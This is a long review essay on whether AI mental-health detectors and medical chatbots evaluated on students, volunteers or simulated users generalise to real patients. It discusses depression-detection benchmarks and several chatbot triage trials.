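Vredenburg, Flett and Krames (1993), in *Analogue Versus Clinical Depression*, defended research on students. They found little support for the arguments against it and reported that studies of students and of patients had generally reached similar results. They also thought that some methodological considerations might favour students. One plausible advantage is that fewer students are on medication or have been in hospital, since both can obscure the effects of depression itself.

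The psychologist James Coyne replied in 1994 that student distress is distinct from clinical depression, which would make high-scoring students a poor model for patients. Several premises could support this view, some much stronger than others.

First, questionnaires and interviews pick out different people. The figures above support this, and so does the way researchers have used the word "depression". *Taxonomy, Assessment, and Diagnosis of Depression During Adolescence* (Compas, Ey and Grant, 1993) separated three constructs in research on adolescents: depressed mood, depressive syndromes (clusters of symptoms that occur together) and depressive disorders. Researchers measure each with different tools. All three include symptoms of general negative emotion, but they differ in whether they also include anxiety and bodily complaints, so people selected for one do not necessarily meet the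 definition of another.

Another premise is that students' distress passes quickly. Students who score high once often score lower a few weeks later. Coyne's side took this to mean that their distress comes and goes, while Flett's side thought that part of the change was regression to the mean. When researchers select people for a high score, they catch some on an unusually bad day, and those people tend to score lower the next time even if nothing in their lives has changed. Either explanation is a problem for an AI study's labels, because some of the students counted as cases would not have been cases had they filled in the questionnaire a week later.

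The most ambitious premise for separating distressed students from diagnosed patients is that clinical depression differs from ordinary distress in kind and not just in degree. Flett, Vredenburg and Krames (1997) argued against this in *The Continuity of Depression in Clinical and Nonclinical Samples*. They divided the issue into four questions, which are roughly whether mild and severe depression involve the same symptoms (phenomenological continuity), whether depressed people form a separate group (typological), whether the causes are the same (etiological), and whether measures of depression work the same way across the range of severity (psychometric). They concluded that most evidence was consistent with continuity, but proposed a two-factor model that allows for some discontinuities.

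Later evidence on whether people fall into separate groups favours Flett's side. Taxometric methods test whether people's scores look like a mixture of two distinct groups or like positions on a single scale. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 taxometric findings on personality and mental disorders. Findings in favour of a continuous scale outnumbered those in favour of distinct groups five to one, and they also predominated for mental disorders. Many of the older findings of distinct groups were probably spurious, since studies that compared their data with simulations were 4.88 times as likely to find a continuum as studies that did not.

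This contradicts the claim that depression is generally a separate category, but Coyne's conclusion can still hold. Blood pressure is also continuous, yet nobody would assume that treatment results from people with slightly above-average readings carry over to patients with dangerously high blood pressure. How well an analogue sample represents patients depends on how far apart the two groups are on the scale and whether their scores have the same causes.

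### What each view implies for an AI detector

If Coyne is right, testing a detector on high-scoring students shows that it can detect distress. That may be useful to a student welfare service, but it is almost no evidence about clinical depression, so the detector's accuracy in patients could be high or low. Measuring that accuracy requires new participants with new labels.

On the continuity view, the student result is relevant but needs adjusting, mostly for the spectrum effect, since the students' cases are milder than the clinic's. Researchers can also test the view's prediction that a detector that responds to depression itself should separate severely ill patients from healthy people more easily than it separates students who score 12 from students who score 8.

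Even if depression in students and patients differs only in severity, the two groups may show different signs of it. Suppose a phone app learns that students who become depressed stop going to lectures. A more severely depressed student may miss even more of them, but a 50-year-old outpatient has no lectures to miss, so the app may not detect that person's depression, however similar it is to the student's. Both sides of the 1990s debate were arguing about the illness, while an AI detector depends on signs that vary with age, occupation and habits.

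The cleanest test would be to run a depression detector developed on students, unchanged, on patients whom psychiatrists have interviewed. Each study below comes close to this in some respects.

### Social-media models tested on diagnosed patients

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) examined a shortcut then common in research on detecting mental illness from people's posts. Researchers could seldom get patients' data, so they relied on public behaviour that suggested a diagnosis. Ernala and colleagues used Twitter data to train three models of this kind for schizophrenia. The first took followers of a schizophrenia support organisation as cases, the second took users who wrote that they had a diagnosis, and the third took a smaller set of those users whom two psychiatrists had judged genuine after reading up to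 21 of their posts. They trained a fourth model on data from patients with a clinical diagnosis.

They then ran all four models on the same held-out group of 20 patients and 9 healthy controls.

| People the model learned from | AUC on similar people | AUC on patients and controls | Patients flagged, of 20 | Controls flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
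| Users who reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

Of the four models, the one with the highest accuracy on in-house data did worst on patients, so anyone choosing by that measure would have picked it.

The word lists explain much of this result. The model trained on followers treated terms such as "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" as signs of schizophrenia. Carers, professionals, campaigners and others who discuss mental illness in public use these words, but the patients seldom did. The same model treated swearing as a sign of health, so it classified a patient who swore a lot as healthy. It also flagged a healthy person who had joked that they were mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. The psychiatrists' screening helped, but the resulting model still missed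 a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

The test group had only 20 patients and 9 controls. With so few people, guessing could plausibly produce an AUC anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73, so only the 0.20 and the 0.82 are clearly different from chance, and the true AUC behind the 0.82 could easily be 0.7.

A difference in platform also confounds the comparison. The three shortcut models were trained on public Twitter accounts, while 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook, often from private accounts. The patient-trained model had the advantage of training on posts from the same platform. Ernala and colleagues compared the language of the two platforms and found a similarity of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls (1 is identical). These scores don't rule out a platform effect, because the posts that psychiatrists had judged genuine had a similarity of 0.98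 to the patients' posts on a similar measure, and the model trained on them still did no better than chance. The change of platform therefore probably caused some of the fall in accuracy, but the study cannot show how much.

The participants were not an analogue sample standing in for patients, because nobody selected them by questionnaire. The study is still relevant to students because it shows that a model can be very good at recognising people whom researchers have labelled as ill, and still have learned something about how those people came to be in the dataset.

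### Phone data from students and from patients

*Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (Adler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used one dataset from students and one from patients. The students were 48 members of a programming class at an American university, whose phones recorded their movement, conversations, phone use and sleep for ten weeks in 2013. The patients were 61 people with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder, in treatment at a New York hospital, whom an earlier team had followed for up to a year. Both groups periodically rated their own sleep and stress, and the models were trained to predict those ratings from the preceding three days of phone data.

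The researchers left out one person at a time, trained a model on everyone else and predicted the left-out person's ratings. They did this once with data from that person's own study and once with both studies combined, using 432 different model settings. With one study's data, the model significantly beat a baseline that always guesses the average rating in 2% to 6% of the settings, depending on the group and the symptom, compared with 4% to 20% with the combined data. After the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, the model still beat the baseline in some settings with the combined data, but in none with a single study's data.

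Mixing in data from the other population usually did not worsen predictions and sometimes improved them, but this does not show that student data transfer to patients. When the combined models predicted a patient, their training data always included other patients, and the researchers did not test whether a model trained only on students could predict patients' ratings. The best models from each approach had similar errors, and 80% or more of the combined settings were no better than guessing the average. Only 15 students had given enough sleep ratings to serve as test cases, and only 9 enough stress ratings.

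Two findings from Adler and colleagues bear on the continuity debate. The students rated their stress higher than the patients with psychosis did. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that distress and disorder can occur separately. Adler and colleagues also tried training each model only on the people whose phone behaviour most resembled that of the person being assessed. This made the training data more similar to the test data but usually did not improve accuracy. People who behave alike do not necessarily feel alike, which is a problem for any detector that infers feelings from behaviour.

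Results for depression also look worse outside a campus. *Beyond Detection* compares phone-based classifiers from different studies, with an AUC of 0.81 among undergraduates at a single university and 0.55 in a sample from across the United States. The second figure is barely better than chance, and a reader who knew only the student result would not have expected it. However, the studies used different methods, and the paper says that it would take a systematic review to settle how well such tools generalise.

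### Older speakers and people with multiple sclerosis

Some models transfer better to a new population. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) trained a language model that predates current chatbots on transcripts of people talking to an app about topics such as home life. The speakers were 18 to 65 years old, with an average age of 30. The model had an AUC of 0.828 on new speakers from the same population and, without retraining, 0.761 on 161 people from a retirement community.

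This is one of the better-controlled comparisons, because the same company collected both sets of recordings with a similar app and labelled both with the PHQ-8. The fall of 0.07 is modest, although the AUC was only 0.69 for recordings from people over 65. So a large change in age alone does not necessarily make a model useless. The study provides less evidence about moving a model from distressed people to diagnosed patients, because the label in both groups was a self-report score and no psychiatrist interviewed anyone.

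The 161 seniors recorded themselves about once a week, and the labels of 42 changed because their PHQ-8 scores were above the cut-off in some sessions and below it in others. The model's AUC was 0.61 for these people and 0.82 for the rest. People whose scores cross the cut-off are presumably close to it most of the time, and a student sample probably contains many of them.

Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, tested a harder transfer, from the general public to people with multiple sclerosis (MS). MS can slow and slur speech, as depression can, so a model trained on the general public might mistake one for the other. The researchers trained models on English interviews and tested them on recordings of 50 Swiss German-speaking people with mild MS. They report that sensitivity and specificity averaged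 66%, or 74% for a version that used only how positive or negative the voice sounds. They describe this as moderate generalisability.

The figures combine results for the 50 people with MS, only 4 of whom scored above the depression cut-off, with results for 44 people from the English interviews, 13 of whom were depressed. The reported sensitivity of 76% corresponds to detecting 13 of the 17 depressed people across both groups. On the English test set alone, the same kind of model had detected all 13. If both results came from the same trained model, it missed all 4 depressed people with MS.

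Four people are far too few to show whether the approach works in MS. The language, recording conditions and depression questionnaire also differed between the groups, and Gonzalez-Machorro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of the disease.

### Audits of the DAIC interviews

The English recordings in the MS study came from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC), a set of interviews in which most participants talk to an animated character on a screen. One version has 189 participants and an extended version has 275. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a systematic review in which 73 of 131 published accuracy estimates for detecting depression from language used DAIC data. Participants are labeled as depressed if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so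 even a perfect result would only show agreement with a questionnaire.

Three audits in 2026 suggest that many results are also much weaker than they seem. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of cutting each interview into short segments and letting segments from one person fall into both the training and the test data. It compared two training sets of equal size, one of which included other segments from the 38 people in the test set. The same model was 97.65% accurate when trained on the set with those segments and 58.74% accurate when trained on the other. It could also identify which of the 38 people was speaking 91% of the time. Once it had learned which voices belonged to depressed people, it could score well with hardly any ability to detect depression. About 70% of the participants in the corpus score below the cut-off, so labelling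 everyone healthy might well have been more accurate than 58.74%.

This mistake is avoidable but not rare. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies, at least six of which made it. Another 16 described their methods too vaguely for the reviewers to tell.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, removed the speech from the DAIC recordings and trained classifiers on what was left. These classifiers had weighted F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.66 to 0.74, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for classifiers trained on the full recordings. Jouaiti and Ma suspect that the models relied on background noise or other quirks of the recordings. But given the numbers of depressed and non-depressed people the paper lists, a program that labelled everyone in DAIC as not depressed would score about 0.66, so the classifiers may have learned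 very little from either the silence or the speech.

Models do better with the words of an interview than with its sound. Ishikawa and Duke gave full transcripts to a general-purpose LLM, without training it on the interviews, and asked it to estimate each person's PHQ-8 answers. Its AUC was 0.825, compared with 0.647 for a classifier trained on the participants' own words. This is encouraging for current LLMs, because a model with no training on the corpus could not have memorised its speakers. Ishikawa and Duke think it unlikely that the LLM had seen the transcripts elsewhere, because access to them is restricted. At its chosen cut-off, the LLM identified 58 of the 86 people above the PHQ-8 threshold and correctly ruled out 138 of the other 189.

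They also tested what the text classifiers respond to by comparing, for each participant, a part of the interview about symptoms with a part that was not. The text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the part about symptoms, while the audio model's estimate did not change. Using talk of symptoms to detect depression is reasonable, and psychiatrists do it too, but it depends on the interviewer asking about symptoms and the person answering openly. The text model may classify a patient as healthy if they conceal suicidal thoughts or talk only about work. Ernala and colleagues' patient who posted about travel is an example of the same problem.

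Small differences in benchmark scores mean little because the official test set has only 56 people. Among the 96 models Ishikawa and Duke compared, the one that ranked first on the official test ranked 41st on the rest of the data, and the one that ranked first on the rest ranked 20th on the official test.

A good DAIC result, with new speakers and a realistic margin of error, can show that a model can predict from an English interview about a person's life who will report many depressive symptoms. It can also show that one method is much better at this than another. It does not measure sensitivity or specificity against a psychiatrist's diagnosis. It also cannot show how the model would classify people with another disorder that resembles depression, because the label does not distinguish them from people with depression.

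### Patients are not one population either

A defender of student samples might argue that "patients" is too crude a category to insist on. *Beyond Detection* cites a study of 3,703 people with diagnosed major depression that found 1,030 different combinations of symptoms, the most common of which occurred in 1.8% of them. If depressed patients differ this much, a model tested on patients at one clinic may do no better at another clinic than a model tested on students.

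There is good evidence that a model's accuracy in one sample may not carry over to another. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud and colleagues (2024) used data from several clinical trials to build models that predicted which people with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs. The models predicted outcomes well within the trial they were built on but did no better than chance in the others. Training a model on all but one of the trials did not improve its predictions for the remaining trial. The models failed to transfer even though all the participants had the same diagnosis and trials are more uniform than ordinary practice. Recognising who is ill is probably easier than predicting who will respond to a drug, so models that detect illness might transfer better, but the gap between accuracy within a trial and accuracy across trials is a reason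 for caution about them too.

Ishikawa and Duke found something similar for detection. They took a published model that had identified depression almost perfectly in one set of Chinese interviews, with an AUC of 0.98, and tested it on two other Chinese datasets. On the first, with 36 people, the AUC was 0.67. The second contained consultation sessions with 62 people, scored on the Hamilton scale, a clinician-rated measure of depression severity. The AUC there was 0.56 when mild depression counted as a case and 0.42 when only severe depression did. A model that tracked severity should have detected severe cases at least as well. The groups were small, and the lower figures may be no different from chance, but a model with a true AUC of 0.98 would not have produced them.

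The objection therefore shows that recruiting people with the right diagnosis is not enough, but it does not make students a better substitute. If accuracy can fall sharply between two groups of patients with the same illness, there is even less reason to expect it to hold when illness severity, age and setting all change at once. Patient studies therefore need to meet a stricter standard. Ernala and colleagues' model, for example, was trained and tested on patients whom one research team had recruited through one health system and its partners. Its AUC of 0.82 would need checking at an unrelated hospital before a clinician there relied on it.

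## Healthy volunteers and patients as chatbot users

A program that looks for depression in old posts or phone logs works on existing data, but when someone asks a chatbot about a new symptom, most of the data are produced during the conversation. The user chooses what to report, the chatbot asks some questions and not others before it answers, and the user then decides what to do. The first and last steps can go wrong even if the model's medical knowledge is excellent. Someone with a dangerous headache may not mention that it came on within seconds, or may see brain haemorrhage in a list of possible causes and settle on migraine from the same list.

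Accuracy depends on both the user and the system. It can change when different people use the same software, or when the same people use software that asks better questions. A trial with healthy volunteers measures how accurate the system is when they use it, and the result may not hold for patients.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost at each step. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sampled each group to resemble the national population. Participants received £2.25 and worked through up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema one evening. The scenarios also described the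 person's daily life and medical history, much of it irrelevant, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

Participants then said which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the conditions they considered plausible, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and both questions directly to the models.

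| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

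When the three models were tested directly, their accuracy on conditions averaged 94.9%. It was 26 percentage points lower in their conversations with participants, and at least another 34 points lower in the participants' final answers. When a relevant condition came up in conversation, participants included it in their final answers at most about half the time. Command R+ conversations contained a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.43 per answer, against 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o users). A developer who compared only the conversations would probably have chosen Command R+.

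The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. People consult a chatbot because they can't judge such things themselves, but when it gives them several possibilities, they still have to judge which are right.

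The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the three model groups combined. It had a similar advantage on the most serious, "red flag" conditions (interval 1.28 to 1.92). If a third of the model users named a relevant condition, this odds ratio means that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of service. Overall, 43% of participants chose correctly, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Yet participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

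The trial's best-known result, that the models alone scored 94.9% at identifying conditions and participants using them scored 34.5%, probably exaggerates how much performance fell. The scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so a model that gave a long list had more chances of a match than a participant who wrote down one condition. Scoring the choice of service doesn't have this flaw, and the average gap there was much smaller, with 56.3% for the models alone against at most 44.2% for participants. That choice also determines whether a sick person gets help in time. Even if no information had been lost in conversation, participants would have chosen the wrong service more than 40% of the time, because the models did.

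### What the transcripts contained

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although the scenario in front of them gave all these details.

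The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the first response was correct, but the model added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. In two others its response focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One British participant received part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users limited what they could learn by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately held back information to test the model.

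In the most striking example, two users of GPT-4o were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, the classic warning sign, yet Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model. The first user left out the sudden onset and the model did not ask about it. Either could have prevented the error, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

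### Exam questions and simulated users

Developers usually rely on cheaper tests than a trial with 1,298 people, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two such tests would have predicted the trial's result. For one, they took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, with scores above 60%, but a model's score on a condition had little relation to how well people did when they used that model for the same condition. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

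The other test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o received a scenario and instructions to play a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three models, and then answered the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, both higher rates than the human participants achieved. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

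The simulation barely showed which scenarios were difficult for people, which makes its inflated average a more serious problem. Where simulated users were 10 points more accurate at choosing a service, people were only 2 to 3 points more accurate, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two. A language model acting from a short prompt was therefore a poor guide to how people would perform, though simulators built from real conversations might do better.

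The simulated users are still useful for separating the effect of people from the effect of the conversation, although Bean and colleagues do not make this comparison. When the models received the whole scenario in one message, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. This fell to 60.7% with simulated users and to 34.5% or less with people, so more than half of the total loss occurred even when no human took part. For the choice of service, the figures were 56.3% for the models alone, 57.3% with simulated users and at most 44.2% with people, so the loss appeared only with people. The split is rough because GPT-4o can't really ignore its medical knowledge when instructed to, and the simulated users may have reached correct answers that a layperson would have missed.

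### How patients differ from people with a script

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their study, in which participants acted as patients, left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Patients differ from these volunteers in ways that could make them perform better or worse with a chatbot.

Patients know more about their own symptoms than a volunteer can learn from a written scenario. If a chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, a patient can answer, while a volunteer whose scenario doesn't mention it has to guess. But the doctor who writes a scenario includes the important facts, and a patient may not know which facts those are. A patient with a sore calf, for example, may not realise that last week's long car journey is relevant. Patients are therefore probably better than volunteers at answering questions and worse at mentioning the relevant facts unprompted, and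 how much each difference matters depends on how much the chatbot asks.

Many chatbots still give advice before asking questions. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with vague, misspelled messages and reveal the danger only later. In July 2026 they ran these on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first reply contained self-care advice in 9 of 12 runs. In one case, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. A short instruction to ask first removed the premature advice from all 12 runs, but only one of the three models then asked the patient with diabetes about illness or medication in its first reply. With four invented cases, each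 run once per model, the test shows that premature advice occurs but can't estimate how often.

Patients have more at stake than a volunteer paid £2.25, so they should read more carefully. But patients can leave whenever they like, while volunteers have to finish to be paid. Only about 7% of the Oxford participants who reached the scenarios dropped out. In a Google trial among people preparing for real appointments, about 42% of conversations ended before covering everything the user had asked for (Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*). Some users may have left early because they already had what they needed. Still, a chatbot that asks its most important question last will ask it of nearly every paid volunteer but far fewer patients.

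Pain, exhaustion and fear probably make chatbots harder to use well, though few studies have measured this directly. Hua and colleagues point out that a patient who feels very unwell might read a chatbot's opening advice about bland food and rest, then close the chat before reaching its question about other illnesses. Frightened patients may also play down or exaggerate their symptoms, which volunteers following a script have no reason to do. Relatives may play symptoms down too. In the 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, which Hua and colleagues cite, adding family or friends who minimised the symptoms greatly changed the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide interval of 3.7 to 36.6). Exaggeration could equally push the advice the other way.

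### Age and health literacy

Older people are less likely to use chatbots for health information, but the difference is small. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people on Prolific and found a correlation of −0.16 between age and such use, so age accounted for under 3% of the variation. Of the 63 people who had used a chatbot for health information, 30 said they had followed its advice and 12 had checked it elsewhere. A survey of crowd workers will miss the older people who find computers hardest to use. The survey also did not test whether a 75-year-old gets worse answers than a 30-year-old. Participants in Google's trial had an average age of 50, so middle-aged and older patients do use these tools when a health app offers one.

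The most suggestive comparison for health literacy is with medical students, who are at the high end of the range. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The Oxford volunteers, by contrast, gained nothing from their models. The cases and tasks differed, so medical training may explain only part of this contrast, but it would help students know which symptoms to report and recognise a sensible suggestion in a list.

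If the benefit grows with knowledge, patients who struggle with medical language should benefit least. Some patients also cannot read a page of text and answer questions about it in writing, as Prolific volunteers can. Reweighting a sample by literacy could correct for this only if the sample included enough people with low literacy.

Studies of real patients also often exclude people who don't already use chatbots. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks around their clinic visits, which is much closer to real use than a scripted task. But it recruited on social media and accepted only people who had already used language models for health. Patients who are new to chatbots, or who tried one and gave up, might behave quite differently.

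A general-purpose chatbot that waits for the user to supply the facts would probably do no better with patients than it did with the Oxford volunteers, and worse with patients who are very ill or have low literacy. A system that takes a proper medical history could well do better with patients, because they can answer its questions from their own experience.

### Trials with patients and newer models

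The Oxford trial used models from 2024, which are now several generations old. Even then, a chatbot deployed differently had much more favourable results. In autumn 2024 the French health insurer Alan tested the chatbot, called Mo, in its medical advice service, where members brought their own questions. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that patients completed a conversation with Mo in 298 of 926 randomised cases. Doctors rated 95% of those conversations good or excellent and none dangerous overall. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who spoke only to a doctor (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5).

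Mo's success does not mean that patients are better users than volunteers. A doctor reviewed every message within 15 minutes, could stop Mo at any time, and spoke to the patient at the end. The doctors also graded what Mo had written, whereas Bean and colleagues graded what the user concluded. If a patient misunderstood Mo's advice, the rating would not show it. Patients could also choose to wait for a doctor, so the sample included only people willing to talk to Mo.

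*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a newer system that runs on Gemini 2.5 and conducts the interview itself. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The Oxford conversations contained about two suggestions each, and a relevant condition came up in 69% of them, with any plausible condition counted as relevant. AMIE had to match a single diagnosis, so it was probably considerably better at getting the necessary facts from people and using them.

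The 90% may be somewhat too high, because the patients' doctors had received AMIE's list before they made their own diagnosis and may have looked for the conditions it suggested and recorded them. Physicians also watched every conversation live. They never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, but *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six.

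The Boston patients were also unusually well placed to use a chatbot. To take part, they needed English as their main language, an account on the clinic's website, a single complaint and a device other than a phone. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Brodeur and colleagues show that patients like these can give a good history to a system that asks for it, but they did not test whether the same patients could have decided correctly what to do without a doctor.

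Google's appointment trial compared different instructions for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 users of a health app to a chatbot with minimal instructions or to one of two structured versions that guided them step by step in preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of completed sessions with the structured versions and 50.6% with the minimal one. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those given a structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those given the minimal one. The model and the kind of user were the same in all three groups, so the difference came from how the chatbot conducted the conversation.

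In the trial by Tan and colleagues, only 1,656 of 5,960 people started using the chatbot, and the analysis included 802 after empty, off-topic and ineligible conversations were removed. Clinicians saw only completed sessions, and surveys came back for 460 of 866 conversations, so the results describe people who were willing to persist. The clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated with how users felt, so a patient who feels well prepared may not be. The trial did not measure whether users understood their condition correctly.

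*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the closest study to a repeat of the Oxford trial. It compared AI with ordinary internet search and, according to its registration, finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, almost five times as many as in Oxford. Its results would show whether the control group again does better with a different model and population.

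Tests without users give no strong reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer ones. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ten models up to GPT-5.2 on 45 cases from real patients. Average accuracy was 63.3%, or 67.6% with instructions modelled on how experts make decisions. Most errors occurred in cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home. The models correctly recommended self-care in only 13.4% of those cases, or 29.8% with the better instructions. Models released since then may do better, but accuracy on complete written cases would still not show how they perform when patients have to supply the facts.

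### ChatGPT Health and the effect of test format

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health tool OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variations, and compared the 960 responses with the urgency doctors had assigned. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors did. It also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians.

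No member of the public took part in this study, so the failures came from the model, the cases or the way the researchers put the question. The study therefore doesn't add to the Oxford trial's evidence that the public can't use chatbots safely. The prompt resembled an exam. The model had to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now), using only the information provided and without asking clarifying questions.

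Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the test format affected models' triage results. They began with 17 cases of their own. On one asthma case, three of five models each chose the right multiple-choice option in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when they could answer in their own words. The other two models were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper concluded that forced multiple choice drove the failures.

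A fuller replication changed that conclusion. The researchers ran the 60 original cases through six models in four formats. A doctor checked that the patient-style versions kept all the medical facts.

| Wording and answer format | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% |
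| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

In this comparison, requiring a letter as the answer reduced the measured failures, partly because of how the researchers converted free answers into letters. They gave all the "under-triaged" free answers a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Yet the text often included advice to get seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, the patient's blood sugar was high. In about 60% of all free answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included a question. In real use the patient would reply, but the researchers scored the first message as final.

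The emergency column is based on only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The original 52% is 33 of 64 responses to the same four cases. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, and the doctor who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma cases needed an emergency department. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The replication results do not show that the tool is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models and not ChatGPT Health. They also collected new responses for each format, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring.

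The same data suggest that missing facts affect accuracy more than a patient's wording does. Rewriting the cases in a patient's voice, with every fact kept, changed overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points in either direction. With free answers, the models were right in 84.7% of cases that included measurements such as vital signs or blood tests, and in 72.6% of cases with only symptoms and history. Someone at home usually has no blood test to report, and the Oxford transcripts suggest that they will often leave out some symptoms too.

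## Volunteers, actors and programs that imitate patients

The Oxford volunteers acted as patients with a headache they had only read about. Many other tests of clinical AI also use simulated conditions. A healthy person simulates a fall by dropping onto a mattress, an actor describes chest pain, or a language model simulates someone with depression. This can be good enough, because a system responds only to what reaches its sensor or chat window, and the text "my chest hurts" is the same whether a patient or an actor types it.

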